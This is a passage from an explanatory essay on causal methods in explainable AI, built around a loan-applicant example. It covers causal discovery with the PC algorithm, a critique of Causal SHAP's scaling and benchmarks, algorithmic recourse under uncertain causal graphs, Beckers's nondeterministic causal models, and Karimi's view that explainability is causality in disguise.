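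With other distributions, the data can show which variable is the cause. Suppose incomes were spread evenly between 20,000 and 100,000, and deposits evenly between 0 and 20,000. Savings would then vary over a range of 20,000 at any income, but the range of possible incomes would depend on savings. Someone with savings of 28,000 could earn from about 26,700 to 93,300, while someone with savings of 50,000 could only earn 100,000. An analyst who assumes that the cause and the remaining factors are independent and that their effects add up would conclude that income affects savings. Discovery methods based on *additive noise models* use this kind of asymmetry.

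A third variable can also settle the direction. If the bank records initial deposits, it will find that they are related to income only among customers with equal savings. This is the pattern of a collider, and it suggests that income and deposits both affect savings.

Even this conclusion depends on assuming faithfulness, which excludes causal models whose effects happen to cancel exactly. The data would fit equally well if a larger deposit raised savings, each extra unit of savings raised income by 3.33, and each extra unit of deposit directly lowered income by 3.33. The two effects of deposits on income would then cancel.

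### What the Causal Hierarchy Theorem rules out

Bareinboim and colleagues proved that data from one of Pearl's levels almost never determine the answers at a higher one, a result called the *Causal Hierarchy Theorem*. "Almost never" here means, in a mathematical sense, that the exceptions make up a negligible share of all possible causal models.

The reversed arrow shows that observations can fail to reveal the effect of an intervention, and experiments can fail to reveal what would have happened to a particular person. An experiment that assigned incomes at random would show which way the arrow points, but it would show each person at only one income. The applicant has 2,500 less in savings than the average person who earns 75,000. If that shortfall stayed with her at an income of 86,000, she would have 28,300 and get the loan. If it came from circumstances that would have been different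 at another income, her savings could be anywhere in the usual range for people who earn 86,000, and her chance of getting the loan would be 65%. The experiment would give the same results in both cases.

Lee and colleagues add that even if we could learn all the equations from data, they would often be too intricate to serve as an explanation. But the theorem covers only what can be learned from data alone. A bank that combines its data with a reliable graph can answer many questions about interventions, and if it also records deposits, it can answer the counterfactual question about the applicant.

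### Learning a graph with the PC algorithm

The *PC algorithm*, named after Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is one of the standard discovery methods. It works in two phases:

1. Connect every pair of variables with a line. Remove the line between two variables if a statistical test finds them independent, either on their own or given some set of other variables.
2. Look for two unconnected variables that share a neighbour. If knowing the neighbour was not what made them independent, the neighbour is a collider, so both lines become arrows into it. Some other arrows then follow, for example because the graph may not contain a loop.

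Given income, savings and deposits, the algorithm's first phase removes the line between income and deposits, and the second phase turns the other two lines into arrows pointing to savings. Given only income and savings, the algorithm leaves the line between them without an arrowhead.

Karimi lists the main obstacles to learning a causal graph from data. Discovery methods usually assume faithfulness and no hidden common causes, and they can return a wrong graph if either assumption fails. He says the amount of data required grows exponentially with the number of variables. Finding the best graph is also NP-hard.

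Measuring how often discovery succeeds on real data is difficult because it requires knowing the true graph. For this reason, Li and colleagues test their advice only on synthetic and partly synthetic data. They also start from a given equivalence class instead of learning one, and they warn that missing, extra or reversed arrows in a learned graph can exclude the true graph from the set of candidates. Methods that use a learned graph therefore inherit its errors, which users may be unable to detect.

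### Causal SHAP

Ng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal SHAP*, combine discovery with attribution, so that the user does not have to supply a graph. They proceed as follows:

1. Learn a graph of the features and the outcome with the PC algorithm.
2. Estimate the strength of each arrow by regression. If several graphs remain, average the estimates over them, using a method called IDA (Intervention calculus when the DAG is Absent).
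3. Multiply the strengths along each path from a feature to the outcome, and add up the paths. This gives the feature's total effect, Wᵢ.
4. Calculate each feature's causal Shapley value from the learned graph.
5. Multiply that value by the feature's share of all the effects, γᵢ = |Wᵢ| / Σ|Wⱼ|, and rescale the results so that they sum to the prediction minus the average.

The multiplication in step 5 gives zero credit to any feature with no path to the outcome. With a correct graph, the safety deposit box would get no credit, even if the prediction model relied on it. This is useful for finding causes, but it misleads anyone who wants to know which features the model uses.

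The same step makes the results depend on the features' units. In the loan example, income has a total effect of 2.5 points per unit and savings has 5, so their shares are one third and two thirds. After rescaling, income gets about 27,600 and savings about −2,600. If the bank records savings in thousands, the effect of savings becomes 5,000 points per unit, and the same procedure gives about −265 for income and 25,265 for savings. Both signs flip, although nothing about the applicant has changed. Putting the features on a common scale first would avoid this, but the published formulas don't do so. Even on a common scale, the rescaling can go wrong if positive and negative values nearly cancel.

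Ng and colleagues used two simulated datasets and two real ones. In the first simulation, smoking and stress raise the risk of lung cancer and also lead people to drink coffee, which has no effect on the risk. Kernel SHAP gave coffee a score of 1.95, while Causal SHAP gave it zero. In the second simulation, diet and sleep affect heart risk through body mass index, which also affects mental health. Causal SHAP gave mental health zero and gave diet and sleep more credit than Kernel SHAP did. Causal SHAP came closest to the benchmark in both simulations.

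The benchmark was not a known causal effect, however. It was ordinary SHAP on a smaller set of features, namely those that lead to the outcome and are not themselves affected by other features. The error calculations left out coffee, mental health and body mass index. (Most of the errors reported for the lung cancer data as root mean squared errors are actually sums of squared errors, but correcting them does not change the ranking.)

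The real datasets cover irritable bowel syndrome, with 31 features and 368 patients, and colorectal cancer, with 21 features and about 22,900 people. Nobody knows the true graph for either, so Ng and colleagues used an *insertion test*, which feeds features to the model in order of their scores and measures how accurate the predictions become. One measure of accuracy was AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

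| Dataset | Causal SHAP | Runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Irritable bowel syndrome | 0.8594 | 0.8589 (a conditional version) |
| Colorectal cancer | 0.6271 | 0.6263 (Kernel SHAP) |

The results varied by about 0.02 between runs, far more than the gaps in the table. Even a larger gap would not have shown that the attributions were causal, because the insertion test rewards features that help with prediction. Having a safety deposit box, for example, would score well among very rich customers. The tests show that the method can ignore a proxy when the PC algorithm finds the right graph, as it did for two small simulated systems, but they don't measure how often the algorithm would do so in a hospital's data.

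### Advice that allows for error

The bank can first check how wrong its equation would have to be for the advice to fail. If the applicant finds a job that pays 86,000, she gets the loan as long as she saves more than about 25.5% of the raise. At 90,000, saving 13.4% is enough. The bank could tell her these figures, since she knows her own habits better than the bank can estimate them from its regression. Karimi likewise recommends sensitivity analysis, which measures how much a slight change to the causal model alters an explanation.

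A bank can also build a safety margin into the advice. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020), which Karimi wrote with Julius von Kügelgen and others, has two methods for users who know the graph but not the equations. The first fits each equation with a *Gaussian process*, which gives a flexible curve and a measure of how uncertain it is at each point. As Li and colleagues describe the method, it recommends an action only if

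average predicted score after the action ≥ 0.5 + γ × standard deviation of that score

where 0.5 is the model's threshold for a good decision and γ sets the degree of caution. Suppose the bank estimates the savings rate at 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and wants her average predicted score to be two standard deviations above its own threshold of zero. Each unit of extra income adds an average of 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The bank should count on only 2 points per unit, so it should tell her to aim for at least 87,500.

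The second method avoids assumptions about the equations. According to *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it calculates an action's average effect. For a job that pays 86,000, it would give the 65% chance calculated above. The survey reports that in experiments on synthetic data, the two methods produced more reliable recommendations than non-probabilistic methods when users had only partial causal knowledge.

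Both methods assume the graph is right. Li and colleagues instead look for an action that works under every graph in the equivalence class. In one of their examples, the data on a mortgage applicant do not show whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. The action that takes the least effort under each graph fails under the other, but changing both savings and debt works under both and takes only slightly more effort.

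In the loan example, the applicant needs to change only one feature. Savings above 30,000 or an income above 100,000 is enough whichever way the arrow points, but an income of 86,000 is enough under only one of the graphs.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in a partly synthetic loan study with eight candidate graphs. The differences between the graphs included the direction of the arrow between income and savings. Each recommendation could raise only one feature. When applicants could raise their savings directly, the search found an action that passed under all eight graphs for 922 of 1,000 people. When they could change only their education, income or loan amount, it found one for 19 people. If a feature affects the decision only through another feature, reversing the arrow between them means that changing the first no longer affects the decision, so one doubtful arrow can rule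 out every available action.

They therefore also tried requiring actions to work under at least half of the graphs. The number of people who received advice without direct access to savings rose from 19 to 202. But a weaker requirement can also lead to bad advice. In a simulation with 20 features in a chain, requiring success under all 20 graphs produced advice for 341 of 1,000 people, and it worked for 251 of them. Requiring success under 80% of the graphs produced advice for 436 people, but it worked for only 184, because the true graph could be among the four under which an action was allowed to fail. Li and colleagues say that a recommendation should come with a list of the graphs under which it fails. An applicant who knows that a recommendation fails if savings drive income can judge that possibility for herself.

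When the data and graph do not determine an answer, one can sometimes calculate *bounds* on it. Suppose the bank knows that income affects savings but not how each person's savings would respond. It refuses 62% of people who earn 75,000, and it would approve 65% of the same people if they earned 86,000. Since it now approves only 38% of them, at least 27% must be people it refuses now but would approve at the higher income. That is 43% of those it refuses. At most, all of those it refuses would get the loan, so the share who would is between 43% and 100%. If a pay rise would never turn an approval into a refusal, the share is exactly 43%. The range shows how much a single number would depend on an assumption like this.

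### Beckers's models without determinism

Beckers's sufficient explanations require deterministic equations. *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers, 2024) drops this requirement by allowing an equation to give several possible values for the same values of the causes. Beckers notes that this can be appropriate even if the universe isn't random, because the factors that would settle a value may not fit neatly into variables with a stable equation.

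Beckers considers a patient who is certain to die without treatment but may recover with it. She goes untreated and dies. In a deterministic model, hidden variables must determine whether she would have recovered with treatment. In his model, she might or might not have recovered, and no fact determines which.

Under his rule for counterfactuals, a variable keeps its actual value if its causes have the same values in the imagined case as in the real one. If the causes' values differ, the variable can take any value its equation allows. When the equations come with probabilities, the rule also gives the probability of each counterfactual outcome. It therefore requires only a graph and the probability of each variable given its causes, which is much less than a full set of deterministic equations.

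This has a drawback in the loan example. If the bank does not record deposits, Beckers's rule draws the applicant's savings afresh at an income of 86,000, and her chance of getting the loan is 65%. Under the deterministic model she would certainly get it, because the model assumes that her shortfall of 2,500 would not change. If that assumption is right, the nondeterministic answer ignores useful evidence; otherwise, the deterministic answer overstates how certain the loan is. The two answers would agree if the bank recorded the deposit.

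*Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) objects that these counterfactuals are unsuitable for making policy. If a coin lands heads and this prevents a disastrous declaration of war, Beckers's rule keeps the actual result, so someone could conclude that tossing coins is a good way to conduct diplomacy. In his reply to an earlier proposal, Beckers had already distinguished a counterfactual about one coin toss from a prediction about the next.

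The distinction matters when people act on explanations. If an unexpected repair bill contributed to the applicant being refused, an explanation of the refusal should keep the bill as it was, but advice for next year should allow for a different one. Nondeterministic models can describe both cases if the user specifies which one they mean.

*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) shows that even in simple cases, some nondeterministic models cannot be extended into a deterministic model whose variables are all realistic, so adding detail does not always restore determinism. In *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2025) gives a definition of actual causes that works with or without determinism.

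### Learning causal variables from pixels

A loan form has fields for income and savings, so the bank at least knows which variables its causal model should contain. An image has only pixels, and a graph of how thousands of pixels affect one another would not help anyone understand why a model classified a tumour as healthy tissue.

*Causal representation learning*, which Bernhard Schölkopf and colleagues set out in 2021, tries to learn the variables and the relations between them together. From a set of images, for example, the system should learn which factors vary, such as the shape of an object and the direction of the light, and which of these factors affect others.

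Learning causal variables from images is harder than ordinary causal discovery because the data may not determine the variables or the causal links between them. If two independent, normally distributed factors with the same spread produce the images, mixing these factors by a rotation gives two new ones that fit the images just as well. If the original factors were tumour size and lighting, for example, the new ones would be meaningless blends of the two. Ruling out such blends requires extra information, such as labels, or images taken before and after an intervention.

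Karimi recommends the approach but presents it as a direction for research. He lists two of its central problems as open questions: how to extract from a neural network concepts that people understand, and when a model built from those concepts remains faithful to what the network does. He also expects standard discovery methods to be too slow for large language models. In their image experiments, Lee and colleagues avoided having to extract concepts by supplying the variables themselves, such as a digit and its hue.

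### Whether explainability is "causality in disguise"

Karimi, who calls explainable AI "causality in disguise", thinks that the field should take on these difficulties directly. He argues that there is a correct standard for judging explanations, the causal model of the relevant system, although it is hard to find. XAI has many methods and no agreement on how to judge them, which people often blame on the lack of a correct explanation to compare them with.

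His claim that the true causal model is sufficient and necessary rests on two theorems about six questions. Two of the questions are about the data, two are about how a model works, and two are about a particular decision. The first theorem is that the true model answers all six. The second is that any model with a wrong equation, or a wrong distribution for the background factors, fails on at least one.

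The first theorem follows from Karimi's definition of a correct answer as the one the true causal model gives. For the second, he also assumes that any two different causal models disagree on at least one of the six questions. A wrong model therefore gets at least one answer wrong.

A bank can still answer some questions correctly with a wrong causal model. If the model reversed the arrow between income and savings, the bank would underestimate how much a pay rise would improve an applicant's score, but it could still correctly calculate the score for any application form.

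Karimi denies that his result is a tautology and compares the true causal model to the Bayes optimal classifier, the best predictor theoretically possible. Nobody has access to that classifier either, yet it defines the goal of prediction methods. The comparison is fair as a description of the goal, but not of how to measure progress toward it. A bank can check its predictions against next year's customers, but it cannot check a causal model the same way, because the reversed model predicts those customers' incomes and savings just as well. To check the causal model, the bank needs an experiment, or a change in the world that acts like one.

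Karimi also discusses the view that structural causal models may be the wrong tool for explanations meant for people. People reason about objects and forces, and they ask what would have happened if an object had not been there or if a reasonable person had acted differently. Such questions are hard to express with a fixed list of variables. Karimi suggests adding higher-level descriptions to causal models, but accepts that these questions may require different tools. He does not insist on structural causal models, since the *potential outcomes* framework is also causal. It compares a person's outcomes under different treatments without requiring an equation for every variable, but he considers it less suited to questions about mechanisms and individuals.

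His practical conclusion is more moderate than his slogan. He accepts that explanations based on correlation may be enough for spotting patterns, biases or anomalies, and says that how much causal knowledge is needed depends on what the user wants to do. He also proposes that users help correct an approximate causal model. The bank could begin by asking the refused applicant how much of a pay rise she would save.
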